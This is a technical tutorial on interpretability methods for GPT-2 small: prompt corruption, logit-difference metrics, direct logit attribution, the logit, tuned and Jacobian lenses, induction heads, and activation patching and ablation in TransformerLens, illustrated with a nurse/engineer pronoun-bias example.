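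Nurses and engineers differ in more than the gender people associate with them. A component that distinguishes hospitals from factories will also show up in the results if it affects the pronoun. One pair of prompts can't show which property the component responds to, so it helps to use several pairs of occupations. Replacing "nurse" with "man" is a different experiment, since it compares a word stereotypically associated with a gender to one that has gender in its meaning. Heimersheim and Nanda advise narrow changes for exploring what each component tracks, and a wide range of prompts for confirming a proposed circuit.

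A task called indirect object identification has become the standard example. Given "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" makes "John" the right answer and leaves the rest of the prompt the same. If the opening is instead changed to "When Mary and John", the names swap places but the right answer is still "Mary". The logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John" should then be similar for the original and reordered prompts, so a patch would have almost no difference to restore.

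### Ways to corrupt a prompt

The examples so far swap a word for a plausible alternative, which Zhang and Nanda (2023) call symmetric token replacement in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. The corrupted prompt is as natural as the clean one and has its own answer, so the experiment can compare two answers. The drawback is that finding matched words takes work.

Corrupting a prompt with a random word or nonsense token takes less effort, but it also changes whether the sentence makes sense. Components that react to odd text may then appear to matter for the task, and the corrupted prompt often has no natural answer. Random words can help show which input a component depends on, however. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Replacing only "Nobel" and then only "Peace" would separate the components that depend on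 each word.

Gaussian noise needs no second prompt. The researcher adds random numbers to the embeddings of the key tokens, typically with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. This works even when no alternative prompt has the right number of tokens. However, such vectors don't occur in training, and the results depend heavily on the amount of noise. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model can sometimes still produce the right answer if the noise is slightly weaker than usual.

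### What each measure hides

The logit difference is the logit of one answer minus the logit of a competing answer. Anything that adds the same amount to both logits cancels, including the shift from centring the unembedding. In the name task, this removes the effect of a component that only promotes names in general. The logit difference also equals the difference between the two log-probabilities, because each log-probability is the logit minus the same normalising term. For one prompt in TransformerLens' *Exploratory Analysis Demo*, "Mary" has a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%, and "John" has a logit of 15.35 and a probability of 4.54%. The logit difference is 2.74, which is also the natural logarithm of 70.07/4.54.

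The same cancellation can hide how likely either answer is. If a model nearly always continues with " they", the difference between " she" and " he" doesn't show that both pronouns are unlikely. The difference can also rise because the wrong answer became less likely, rather than because the right one became more likely. Reporting both probabilities alongside the difference reveals these cases.

Probability is easier to understand, but its response to a component depends on the starting point. Suppose that a head adds 2 to the logit of the right answer and leaves all other logits unchanged:

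| Probability before | Probability after | Change in log-probability | Change in logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.99 | 2 |
| 50% | 88.1% | 0.57 | 2 |
| 99% | 99.9% | 0.01 | 2 |

The head does the same thing in each row, but it looks important only in the middle row when measured by probability. Log-probability works well while the answer is unlikely but barely changes once the answer is nearly certain. Neither measure can distinguish a component that promotes "Mary" over "John" from one that promotes both names over all other words.

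KL divergence compares the entire output distribution P with the one from the clean run:

D_KL(P_clean ‖ P) = Σ_t P_clean(t) log(P_clean(t)/P(t))

The divergence between two next-token distributions is zero when they match, and a patch counts as helpful if it reduces the divergence. This measure suits tasks without an obvious pair of answers. It is too broad for a question about gender, because it counts a shift from " the" to " a" as well as a shift from " she" to " he".

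### The normalised score

A logit difference of 0.6 after a patch means little without the values from the two unpatched runs. Researchers therefore usually report

score = (patched − corrupted)/(clean − corrupted)

If the logit difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt, −3.0 on the corrupted prompt and 0.6 after copying a clean activation into the corrupted run, the score is (0.6 + 3.0)/(3.0 + 3.0) = 0.6, so the patch closed 60% of the gap. A score below 0 means the patch moved the output further from the clean result, and a score above 1 means it moved the output past the clean result. The next sections also use patches in the opposite direction, which copy a corrupted activation into the clean run.

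Scores around 0.5 need careful interpretation when the two runs are mirror images, as here. A patch that destroyed all information about the names would bring the logit difference to 0 and score 0.5 without restoring anything. The log-probability of the right answer helps distinguish lost information from recovery.

The score becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted results are close. If they are 0.3 and 0.1, a change of 0.3 gives a score of 1.5. One such pair can dominate an average of scores, so it's safer to average the logit differences first and normalise once, as the TransformerLens demo does. Zhang and Nanda found a similar problem in a published measure for arithmetic, which divides by the right answer's probability in the corrupted run. That probability was usually tiny after token replacement, and dividing by it greatly exaggerated the differences between layers.

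### How much the choices change the result

Zhang and Nanda compared the methods by copying clean activations into corrupted runs. For the name task, they used 500 prompts and patched the output of each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads in turn. They corrupted the second mention of the repeated name, either by swapping in the other name or by adding noise. They counted a head as detected if its effect was two standard deviations from the mean. In the table, 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

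| Corruption | Measure | Heads that help | Heads that hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name swap | Logit difference | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Name swap | Probability | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7 |
| Name swap | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Logit difference | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10, 9.9 | 10.7, 11.10 |
| Noise | Probability | 3.0, 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |
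| Noise | KL divergence | 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 | 0.10, 10.7, 11.10 |

Some of these differences may arise only because a head falls just short of an arbitrary threshold. Head 0.10 is a more serious case. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that it helps the model detect the repeated name, but with noise it appears to hurt. It takes the noisy embeddings directly as input, and its usual attention pattern largely disappears.

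Noise also disturbed later heads. Three heads called name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, normally copy the right name to the output. On clean prompts, their attention to that name averaged 0.58. With noise, it fell to 0.26, and their attention to the other name was 0.21. Restoring the values of the heads that steer the name movers recovered 104% of the logit difference lost to a name swap, but only 49% of the difference lost to noise. Zhang and Nanda call this tentative evidence that noise breaks the mechanism under study as well as removing information from it.

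Probability did not detect head 11.10 after the name swap because the right name had an average probability of only 0.03 in the corrupted run, and no patch could lower it by more than that. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, and the threshold for detecting a harmful head was −0.027. When Zhang and Nanda replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005, and this measure did not detect either harmful head, though the logit difference still detected both.

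The choice of which tokens to corrupt mattered even more. None of the six combinations in the table found name movers 9.6 and 10.0. When Zhang and Nanda corrupted the first mentions of both names instead, most combinations found all three name movers. But none found heads 5.5, 7.9, 8.6 or 8.10, so either experiment alone would have missed part of the circuit.

They also used 145 pairs of factual prompts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", with the larger GPT-2 XL. When they restored five neighbouring MLPs at a time, noise produced a clear peak around layer 16, while token replacement did not. Across their settings, the peak was two to five times as high with noise. But for addition and subtraction in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, token replacement gave the sharper peak, by up to four times.

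The choice of measure affected where in the sentence the facts seemed to be processed. With token replacement, the total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. With noise, the ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, so the effect was larger at the last token when measured by probability, but larger at the middle tokens when measured by logit difference.

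Zhang and Nanda recommend token replacement and logit difference, and suggest corrupting different tokens where the task allows it. Their advice is a sound default for a question about two pronouns. A component that stands out under several reasonable choices is a safer finding than one that depends on a single setting. For example, in a small model that completes Python documentation, heads 3.0 and 3.6 stood out with both corruptions and all three measures.

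### Checks before looking inside

The first check is that the model shows the behaviour at all:

```python
from transformer_lens import utilities

utilities.test_prompt("The nurse said that", [" she", " he"], model)
```

This prints the rank of each answer and the most likely next tokens with their probabilities. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.utils module* reference, the older `utils` module, which many tutorials import, is deprecated. In their arithmetic experiments, Zhang and Nanda discarded prompts that the model answered wrongly, which makes sense for studying how a model adds. But in a study of bias, dropping occupations that show no bias would make the bias look more general than it is, so the researcher should report how many were dropped.

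The effect should also hold when the prompt is reworded. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) reports that new places and objects in the name task lowered the average logit difference only from 3.73 to 3.47. Other behaviours are more sensitive to wording. In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026), Llama-3.2-3B had to count ten repeated tokens under five wordings of the same instruction. It answered 14 for one wording, 8 for two and 10 for the other two.

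Rewording a prompt may change the mechanism a model uses even when the answer stays the same. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) describes two groups of sentence templates for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small whose circuits had almost no overlap. But *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found a 74.9% overlap in edges after rewording an instruction to Qwen2.5-7B, slightly more than the 65–70% between circuits from two halves of the same data. Researchers can't know in advance whether rewording will change the circuit, so the first round of tests should include at least two templates.

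Finally, an average can hide differences between prompts. If six occupations have a logit difference of 2 and four have −2, the mean is 0.4, although none of them has a preference that weak. The variation is milder in the TransformerLens demo, where eight name prompts average 3.55 but range from 1.72 to 5.77. The prompts come in four pairs, and each name in a pair is the right answer once, so a general preference for one name cancels in the average. In all four pairs, the logit difference is larger when the right answer is the second name in the sentence. The cause could be the names or their order, and running the prompts with the names in reverse order would help to show which.

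## Reading each component's contribution to the output

Once a prompt pair shows a clear logit difference, the usual first step is to find which components add to it. A researcher can do this with one cached run, before changing anything in the model.

### Direct logit attribution

After the last layer, the residual stream at each position is a sum of component outputs, x = Σ_k c_k. In compatibility mode every c_k has a mean of zero, and the final normalisation only divides by σ. The logit difference between " she" and " he" is therefore

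logit difference = Σ_k c_k · (u_she − u_he)/σ + constant

Here u_she and u_he are the columns of the unembedding matrix for the two tokens. The constant is the difference between their biases and doesn't depend on the prompt. Each term in the sum is one component's direct contribution, and researchers call this calculation direct logit attribution.

In a toy model whose residual stream has four numbers, with u_she = (1, 1, 0, −2) and u_he = (−1, 1, 0, 0), the difference u_she − u_he is (2, 0, 0, −2).

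| Component | Vector it writes | Dot product with (2, 0, 0, −2) | Contribution (σ = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, −1, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 |
| Attention head | (3, −1, −1, −1) | 8 | 4 |
| MLP | (−2, 0, 3, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Sum | (2, −2, 2, −2) | 8 | 4 |

The head pushes strongly towards " she", and the MLP pushes slightly towards " he". σ has to come from the whole stream, because normalising each vector by its own standard deviation would give contributions of 2.83, 4.62 and −1.07, which add up to 6.38 instead of 4. A contribution doesn't predict exactly what would happen without the component, because removing the component also changes σ. Removing the MLP's vector would raise σ to 2.35 and the logit difference to 4.26, whereas subtracting the MLP's contribution in the table gives 5.

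In TransformerLens, the object that `run_with_cache` returns has functions for this:

```python
model.enable_compatibility_mode()
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache("The nurse said that")

parts, labels = cache.decompose_resid(return_labels=True)
contributions = cache.logit_attrs(
    parts, " she", incorrect_tokens=" he")[:, 0, -1]
```

For GPT-2 small, `decompose_resid` returns 26 vectors per position: the two embeddings and the outputs of 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs. `stack_head_results` splits the attention outputs into 144 heads, and `get_full_resid_decomposition` goes down to single neurons, which takes a lot of memory. `logit_attrs` already divides by the stored σ, using `apply_ln_to_stack`, so setting `apply_ln=True` during the decomposition would divide twice. TransformerLens' reference page *transformer_lens.ActivationCache* describes these functions as tools for HookedTransformer.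 On the bridge, it's worth checking that the contributions add up to the model's own logit difference, apart from a gap that is the same for every prompt.

An example on that page makes an easy indexing mistake. It runs a tiny model on "Why did the chicken cross the" and looks for the attention layer that contributes most to " road". The contributions have the shape (10, 1, 7), for ten components, one prompt and seven positions. `torch.argmax` flattens this table and returns 5. The example uses 5 as the component index, counting from zero, and so picks attention layer 3. But entry 5 of the flattened table is the token embedding's contribution at the position of "cross". Selecting the last position before calling `torch.argmax`, as `[:, 0, -1]` does above, prevents the error.

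Studying bias requires each component's contributions for both prompts, just as it requires the model's output for both. The relevant heads are those that push towards " she" more strongly after "nurse" than after "engineer".

### The logit lens

Attribution treats each component separately. The logit lens takes the whole residual stream h_ℓ at layer ℓ and applies the final normalisation and unembedding to it, as if the model had no further layers:

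lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in 2020 in *interpreting GPT*. In TransformerLens, `accumulated_resid(apply_ln=True)` returns the normalised streams, and the user multiplies them by `model.W_U`. In the chicken example, " road" starts at rank 4,442 among 50,257 tokens, where rank 0 is the top prediction. After each of the first seven layers, its rank is 382, 982, 1,160, 408, 145, 78 and 387, and after the eighth and last layer it is 6. The prediction doesn't improve steadily, and one layer before the end the lens gives little sign of the final result.

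This is partly because the lens, as *U-Space* (2026) points out, implicitly treats all the remaining layers as the identity, as if they passed the stream on unchanged. This approximation is fair near the output but poor near the input, where the model may represent "road" in a direction that later layers still have to convert. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) reports that the logit lens is biased towards certain tokens, is unreliable in early layers and fails completely for some models, including BLOOM and OPT.

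Good ranks can also be misleading because common tokens tend to have larger output biases, so a lens can score well by predicting commas and spaces. In *J-Lens* (2026), a blog post by a self-described beginner, removing this bias worsened the correct token's rank at the first layer of GPT-2 small from 43 to 910. Comparing the same two answers across a clean and a corrupted prompt avoids the problem, because the bias is the same in both.

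### The tuned lens

The tuned lens, which Belrose, Furman and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, learns a correction for each layer:

T_ℓ(h) = A_ℓ h + b_ℓ

Training adjusts the matrix A_ℓ and the vector b_ℓ to minimise the KL divergence between the lens's prediction and the model's final output. In GPT-2 small, each layer's correction has 590,592 learned parameters. Belrose and colleagues found that this lens predicted the output more reliably and with less bias than the logit lens in models with up to 20 billion parameters.

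The Tuned Lens documentation includes an example that applies the lens to GPT-2 small activations cached with TransformerLens. It uses sentences such as "The war lasted from 1221 to 12", where the next token should be a number larger than 21. Layers 8 to 11 contributed most to the model's preference for an end year three years after the start year over one three years before it, though the MLP in layer 11 seemed to reduce the model's confidence. The example loads the model with `fold_ln=False` because the lens applies the final normalisation itself, including its learned weights.

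However, a tuned lens can predict the final output without showing what a layer contains. Because its correction is trained on outputs, it can map an early signal to the answer that usually follows, before the model has computed that answer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) describes an extreme case in the first third of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. There, A_ℓ was close to the identity, and nearly all of the tuned lens's advantage came from b_ℓ, which is the same for every input.

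### The Jacobian lens and its variants

Gurnee and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, proposed the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, as an alternative in July 2026. A Jacobian is a matrix of derivatives. In this case, each entry gives the change in one coordinate of the final residual stream per small change in one coordinate of the stream at layer ℓ. The lens averages these matrices over prompts, over positions t, and over the same and all later positions t′:

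J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Setting J_ℓ to the identity gives the logit lens. For each prompt, computing the matrices takes one backward pass per dimension of the residual stream, which is 768 passes for GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens, but 10 prompts were enough to beat the other two lenses in their tests.

Nanda explains the J-lens's advantage over the tuned lens in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). The tuned lens is a regression on outputs, so it picks up whatever the later layers usually compute when a concept is present. The J-lens uses a derivative, which measures the effect of adding slightly more of the concept, a change too small to trigger that further computation. Including later positions also matters. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word after "Michael Jordan" but may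 well come up soon. Versions of the J-lens that used only one position did only slightly better than the logit lens.

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues wrote six sets of prompts that require an intermediate idea found in neither the prompt nor the answer. One prompt is about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. The J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red" in progressively later layers. The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red", but it produced meaningless fragments before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% onwards. The J-lens found the intermediate idea more often than either alternative on all six sets, though its lead over the logit lens was small for factual questions like this one. Removing its direction for the intermediate word also changed the output about twice as much on these questions. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting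 the next token, and the tuned lens remains the best choice for that task.

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) describes a model that had to think of a sport without naming it. The model wrote about a boot hitting a sphere, and at a middle layer the J-lens gave the unnamed sport a probability of 0.54. The logit lens, applied to the same vector, returned punctuation with probabilities of about 0.001.

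The J-lens can only name concepts that are single tokens, and its results are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the model. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) showed that the averaging favours directions whose effects grow across layers and stay similar across positions and contexts. A direction that the model uses differently in each context may cancel out of the average, so a concept's absence from the lens's output is weak evidence that the model doesn't represent it.

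Later variants address some of these problems:

- In *R-Lens* (2026), Blank and colleagues treat several nonlinear steps as fixed during the backward pass, including the division by σ, so that fewer errors build up on the way to the early layers. For a prompt about the country where sushi originated, the R-lens showed "Japan" at layer 2 and the J-lens at layer 14. The smallest models they tested showed no improvement.
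- The J++ lens, which Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe in *Circuits Updates*, sorts a layer's activations into clusters and computes a Jacobian for each. Learned weights then combine the matrices, mainly by discarding clusters that give poor results. It includes the R-lens changes and recovered intermediate ideas more reliably than either earlier version, in what Ayonrinde and Lindsey present as preliminary work.
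- Gurnee and colleagues' template lens handles longer words by averaging activations from passages that are about to use them. Where the J-lens showed the fragments "black" and "ext", it showed "blackmail". Like the tuned lens, it sometimes gives the answer too early.

For GPT-2 small, the plain logit lens is still a sensible default. In the *J-Lens* post, it beat the Jacobian lens (J-lens) at all 11 layers tested. Much of the comparison used the next token, which the J-lens isn't meant to predict, but the J-lens also did worse on the five tokens after it. The post computed its J-lenses from at most 150 prompts and didn't test for intermediate ideas, so the result is weak evidence about larger models. Hugging Face's *Jacobian Lens* page has ready-made matrices for those models.

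### Attention patterns and induction heads

Lenses show what the residual stream contains at a position but not how that information got there. Only attention heads move information between positions, so the next step is to examine their attention patterns. Induction heads are the best-known case in which the pattern reveals the algorithm.

Suppose that a news article has mentioned "Michael Jordan" and now contains "Michael" again. Two heads in different layers work together to predict "Jordan":

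1. At the first "Jordan", a head in an earlier layer attends to the token just before it and writes to the stream, in effect, "the previous token was Michael". Researchers call this a previous-token head.
2. At the second "Michael", the induction head's query matches keys that carry this message. It therefore attends to the first "Jordan".
3. The induction head's OV matrix copies the identity of the token it attends to, which raises the logit of "Jordan".

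An article about basketball is a poor test, because the model may have memorised the name. TransformerLens' *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook* instead uses 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 again. Nothing learned about language helps with such a sequence, yet GPT-2 small goes from very bad predictions in the first half to very good ones in the second. When the model reaches a token for the second time, an induction head should attend to the token after its first occurrence, which is always 49 places back. The induction score is the average attention over that distance:

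```python
L = 50
first = torch.randint(1000, 10000, (10, L))
tokens = torch.cat([first, first], dim=1)
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(
    tokens, names_filter=lambda name: name.endswith("hook_pattern"))

pattern = cache["blocks.5.attn.hook_pattern"]
stripe = pattern.diagonal(offset=1 - L, dim1=-2, dim2=-1)
scores = stripe[..., 1:].mean(dim=(0, 2))   # one score per head
```

A head that spread its attention evenly would score about 0.014, and one that always put all its attention 49 positions back would score 1. In GPT-2 small, head 5.5 scores extremely high, and it is one of the heads that Zhang and Nanda found to help in the name task.

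The score measures only where a head looks, not what it copies. For a head at position i, the direct contribution from position j is

A_ij (u_she − u_he) · W_OV x_j / σ

where x_j is the normalised vector that the head reads. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the start-of-text token and 10% to "nurse". If full attention would add 0.1 to the logit difference from the first and 3 from the second, the actual contributions are 0.09 and 0.3, so the position with a ninth of the attention matters more than three times as much. The words under the pattern can mislead too. By the middle layers, the vector at "said" may hold information that earlier heads brought there from "nurse", and a head that attends to "said" may be collecting exactly that.

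### Indirect effects and unused signals

Direct attribution measures only what a component adds directly to the final sum. The previous-token head may contribute almost nothing to the logit of "Jordan", because it acts at a different position and its output affects the prediction only through the induction head. Yet without that output, the induction head would have nothing to match. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) describes a similar problem for heads whose output points towards the answer only after a later MLP transforms it. These heads score low, and correcting the calculation with a tuned lens doesn't help, because a linear map can't reproduce what the MLP does.

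Conversely, a lens, like a linear probe, can pick up information that doesn't affect the answer. When GPT-2 or a similar model processes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it probably retrieves many facts at "Jordan", before it reaches "sport". Nanda's examples are "basketball" and "Chicago". A lens might show both, although only "basketball" is the answer. He expects the J-lens to produce false positives and considers it more useful for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. Similarly, if a lens shows " she" at "nurse", the model has made the association, but the pronoun it predicts three words later may depend on something else.

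## Testing causes by activation patching

Activation patching changes an activation and measures the effect on the prediction, so it can show whether the model uses a signal that a lens has found.

### A single patch

Take "The nurse said that" as the clean prompt and "The engineer said that" as the corrupted one. The basic procedure is:

1. Run the clean prompt and store its activations and logit difference.
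2. Run the corrupted prompt and record its logit difference.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one activation with the stored clean one.
4. Convert the new logit difference into the normalised score, where 0 matches the corrupted run and 1 matches the clean run.
5. Remove the patch and repeat steps 3 and 4 for the next component.

After the patch, the model computes everything downstream from the new value, so the score includes the indirect effects that direct logit attribution misses.

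The code below carries out the first four steps for head 4 in layer 7, with the same prompts and `logit_diff` function as before and a freshly loaded bridge:

```python
import torch
torch.set_grad_enabled(False)      # saves memory
model.enable_compatibility_mode()

clean_logits, clean_cache = model.run_with_cache(clean)
clean_diff = logit_diff(clean_logits)
corrupted_diff = logit_diff(model(corrupted))

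def score(logits):
    return (logit_diff(logits) - corrupted_diff) / (clean_diff - corrupted_diff)

name = "blocks.7.attn.hook_z"

def restore(z, hook):
    z[:, :, 4, :] = clean_cache[name][:, :, 4, :]
    return z

patched = model.run_with_hooks(corrupted, fwd_hooks=[(name, restore)])
print(score(patched))
```

*PatchLens* (2026), a project that adapts these methods for non-experts, notes that one patch takes three forward passes. The two unpatched runs can be reused for every later patch on the same pair of prompts, so each further component needs only one more pass. Testing every head in GPT-2 small takes 144 patched runs.

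### Sweeping the whole model

The module `transformer_lens.patching` automates the repetition. Its general function, `generic_activation_patch`, goes through every combination of indices, such as layer and position, and calls `run_with_hooks` once for each. Ready-made versions cover the usual activations:

```python
from transformer_lens import patching

stream = patching.get_act_patch_resid_pre(
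    model, corrupted, clean_cache, score)
heads = patching.get_act_patch_attn_head_out_all_pos(
    model, corrupted, clean_cache, score)
mlps = patching.get_act_patch_mlp_out(
    model, corrupted, clean_cache, score)
```

The cost depends on how finely the sweep divides the model. These are the figures for GPT-2 small and a prompt of 15 tokens:

| Function, after `get_act_patch_` | What each patch replaces | Shape of result | Patched runs |
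|---|---|---|---|
| `resid_pre` | Residual stream entering a layer, at one position | (12, 15) | 180 |
| `attn_out` or `mlp_out` | Output of an attention layer or MLP, at one position | (12, 15) | 180 |
| `attn_head_out_all_pos` | One head's output, at all positions | (12, 12) | 144 |
| `attn_head_out_by_pos` | One head's output, at one position | (12, 15, 12) | 2,160 |
| `attn_head_all_pos_every` | One head's output, query, key, value or pattern, at all positions | (5, 12, 12) | 720 |
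| `attn_head_by_pos_every` | The same five activations, at one position | (5, 12, 15, 12) | 10,800 |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend starting with the residual stream and then moving to finer units. The first sweep shows which positions matter, so the researcher can then pass `generic_activation_patch` a list of only those positions. A batch of eight prompt pairs needs the same number of calls as one pair, though each call takes more computation. Patching is still slow for large models, so researchers often use gradients to estimate the results instead.

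The order of dimensions in the results varies between patching functions. According to the TransformerLens reference, the by-position sweep of head outputs returns layer, position and head, while the by-position sweep of attention patterns returns layer, head and position. GPT-2 small has 12 heads, so with a 12-token prompt the two results have the same shape, and a plot with swapped axes would look normal.

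### The patching module on TransformerBridge

Larson lists patching among the features that carry over to the bridge, but the patching module predates the bridge, and its documentation still specifies a HookedTransformer. The module looks up activations by their older names, such as `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre`, and is written for a `hook_z` with a separate head dimension. Compatibility mode provides both the older names and the head dimension. Without it, the tensor at `hook_z` has 768 numbers per position and no head dimension, so an index meant for head 4 would select a single coordinate.

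A researcher can call `enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)` to get the module while keeping the original Hugging Face weights. With or without that argument, TransformerLens warns against calling the function twice on the same model, because the second call processes the weights again.

It's worth testing the combination before relying on it. TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/patching.py* (2025) shows that the project's automated tests executed only 47% of the module's statements in July 2025, before the bridge's release. Fortunately, some patches have known answers:

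```python
print(stream[0])      # 0, 0, 1, 0, 0
print(stream[:, :2])  # all zeros
print(heads[7, 4] - score(patched))  # 0
```

The five positions hold the start-of-text token, "The", "nurse", "said" and "that". Before the first layer, the two prompts differ only at "nurse", so restoring the stream there must reproduce the clean run, and restoring it at any other position must have no effect. The first two positions come before the changed word and can't receive information from it, so their scores must be 0 in every layer. The last line checks that the module matches the handwritten hook. All of these checks should pass to within rounding error.

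### Sufficient and necessary components

Copying a clean activation into the corrupted run tests whether it is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying a corrupted activation into the clean run tests whether the clean one was necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these directions denoising and noising, although neither has to involve random noise. The module restores clean activations by default, but swapping the inputs reverses it:

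```python
_, corrupted_cache = model.run_with_cache(corrupted)
damage = 1 - patching.get_act_patch_attn_head_out_all_pos(
    model, clean, corrupted_cache, score)
```

An unpatched clean run scores 1, so `damage` is the share of the gap that each patch opens up.

The two tests can give opposite answers. Heimersheim and Nanda show this with three components, A, B and C, of which only C affects the output directly. Suppose A and B are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. The table gives the value of C after each patch.

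| Patch | C = A AND B | C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean A into corrupted run | 0 (no effect) | 1 (restores) |
| Clean C into corrupted run | 1 (restores) | 1 (restores) |
| Corrupted A into clean run | 0 (breaks) | 1 (no effect) |
| Corrupted C into clean run | 0 (breaks) | 0 (breaks) |

B behaves like A. If the model needs both, restoring one leaves the other corrupted, so a sweep that patches clean activations into the corrupted run finds only C. If either is enough (an OR case), corrupting one leaves the other intact, so a sweep that patches corrupted activations into the clean run finds only C. A figure caption in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) recommends the second sweep for identifying OR cases, but it misses A and B.

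In a transformer, an AND can arise when a later head depends on an earlier one, and an OR when two heads carry the same information. Patching both heads together handles either case, because restoring both restores the output of an AND, and corrupting both breaks an OR. But it is hard to know which pairs to try, since GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads.

A patch with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a component is irrelevant. *PatchLens* interprets an unchanged output as a sign that the relevant information was elsewhere, but in the AND case A carries half of what the model needs. A component is safer to rule out if patches in both directions leave the output unchanged, though an untested combination might still reveal a role for it.

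Patching can also make a late component appear solely responsible for a prediction. In Heimersheim and Nanda's imagined "Nobel Peace" circuit, a head in layer 0 copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in layer 1 combines the two words and promotes "Prize". If the corrupted prompt is random words, corrupting the head, the neuron or either word's embedding breaks the prediction, so all of them are necessary. Only the neuron is sufficient by itself. Patching in its clean value restores the prediction while the head and both embeddings remain corrupted, because that value already reflects their clean outputs.

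A sufficient set is therefore a cross-section of the circuit through which all the relevant information passes. The researcher has to look further upstream or patch in the other direction to find the remaining parts. Neither test shows that a set of components is the smallest possible.

Both results also depend on what the prompts share. Restoring an activation from the nurse prompt may raise " she" only because the rest of the engineer prompt already makes a pronoun likely. Heimersheim and Nanda note that restoring tends to detect too little and corrupting too much, and that using prompts that differ only narrowly helps with both problems. For nurses and engineers, the choice of clean prompt is arbitrary, so it makes sense to run the sweep in both directions and report any head that stands out in only one direction.

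### How ablation differs

Ablation replaces an activation with a value meant to carry no useful information, most simply zero. In one TransformerLens demo, setting the value vectors of head 8 in layer 0 to zero raises the model's loss on a sentence from 3.999 to 5.453. (The head is labeled 7 in the accompanying text, but the code uses 8.) The loss is the average negative log-probability of the correct next token, so the geometric mean of these probabilities fell by a factor of about 4.3. The head evidently matters for this sentence, but the experiment doesn't show what it contributes.

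The damage may even have little to do with the head's usual function. Suppose a head writes (5, 1) to the residual stream after "nurse" and (5, −1) after "engineer". The second number sets the logit difference. On ordinary text the first number is always 5, but a later neuron subtracts 4 from the logit difference if that number falls below 3.

| Replacement in the nurse run | Head's output | Logit difference | Change |
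|---|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Zero | (0, 0) | −4 | −5 |
| Mean of both prompts | (5, 0) | 0 | −1 |
| Value from the engineer run | (5, −1) | −1 | −2 |

Zero ablation makes the head look very important, but four fifths of the change comes from how the neuron responds to a state the model never normally reaches. Folding the value biases also changes what remains when a head's output is set to zero, so zero isn't a fixed reference point.

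Mean ablation keeps the constant part of the output and removes what varies across a dataset, so its effect depends on the dataset. Averaging over occupation prompts removes the occupation, while averaging over general text also removes information about the type of sentence. The mean can also be a value the head never writes. This head always writes 1 or −1 as its second number, so later components may never have received a 0.

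Resampling ablation replaces a component's activation with its activation on another prompt. If that prompt is a matched corrupted one, this is the same as patching a corrupted activation into the clean run. The new value is one the component produces on a real prompt, which is why *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* describes resampling as the method that changes the data distribution least. But the combination of activations may still never occur in a normal run, because one head now reflects an engineer while the rest of the model reflects a nurse.

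Heimersheim and Nanda recommend patching over ablation in most situations. Patching disrupts the model less and controls for whatever the two prompts have in common, whereas ablation can also pick out components that do the same thing for both. Ablation is still useful when no matched prompt exists or when the researcher wants to know whether a component matters for anything.

### Reading a heat map

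Sweeps usually end up as heat maps, with one coloured cell per patch. A map of the residual stream has a row for each layer and a column for each token. Here are some invented scores for the nurse prompt:

| Stream entering | The | nurse | said | that |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 4 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Layer 8 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Layer 11 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

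The relevant information starts at "nurse" in the top rows, moves to "said", and reaches "that", where the model makes its prediction, in the bottom rows. Each row shows the residual stream as it enters a layer, so a change that first appears in row 8 comes from layer 7.

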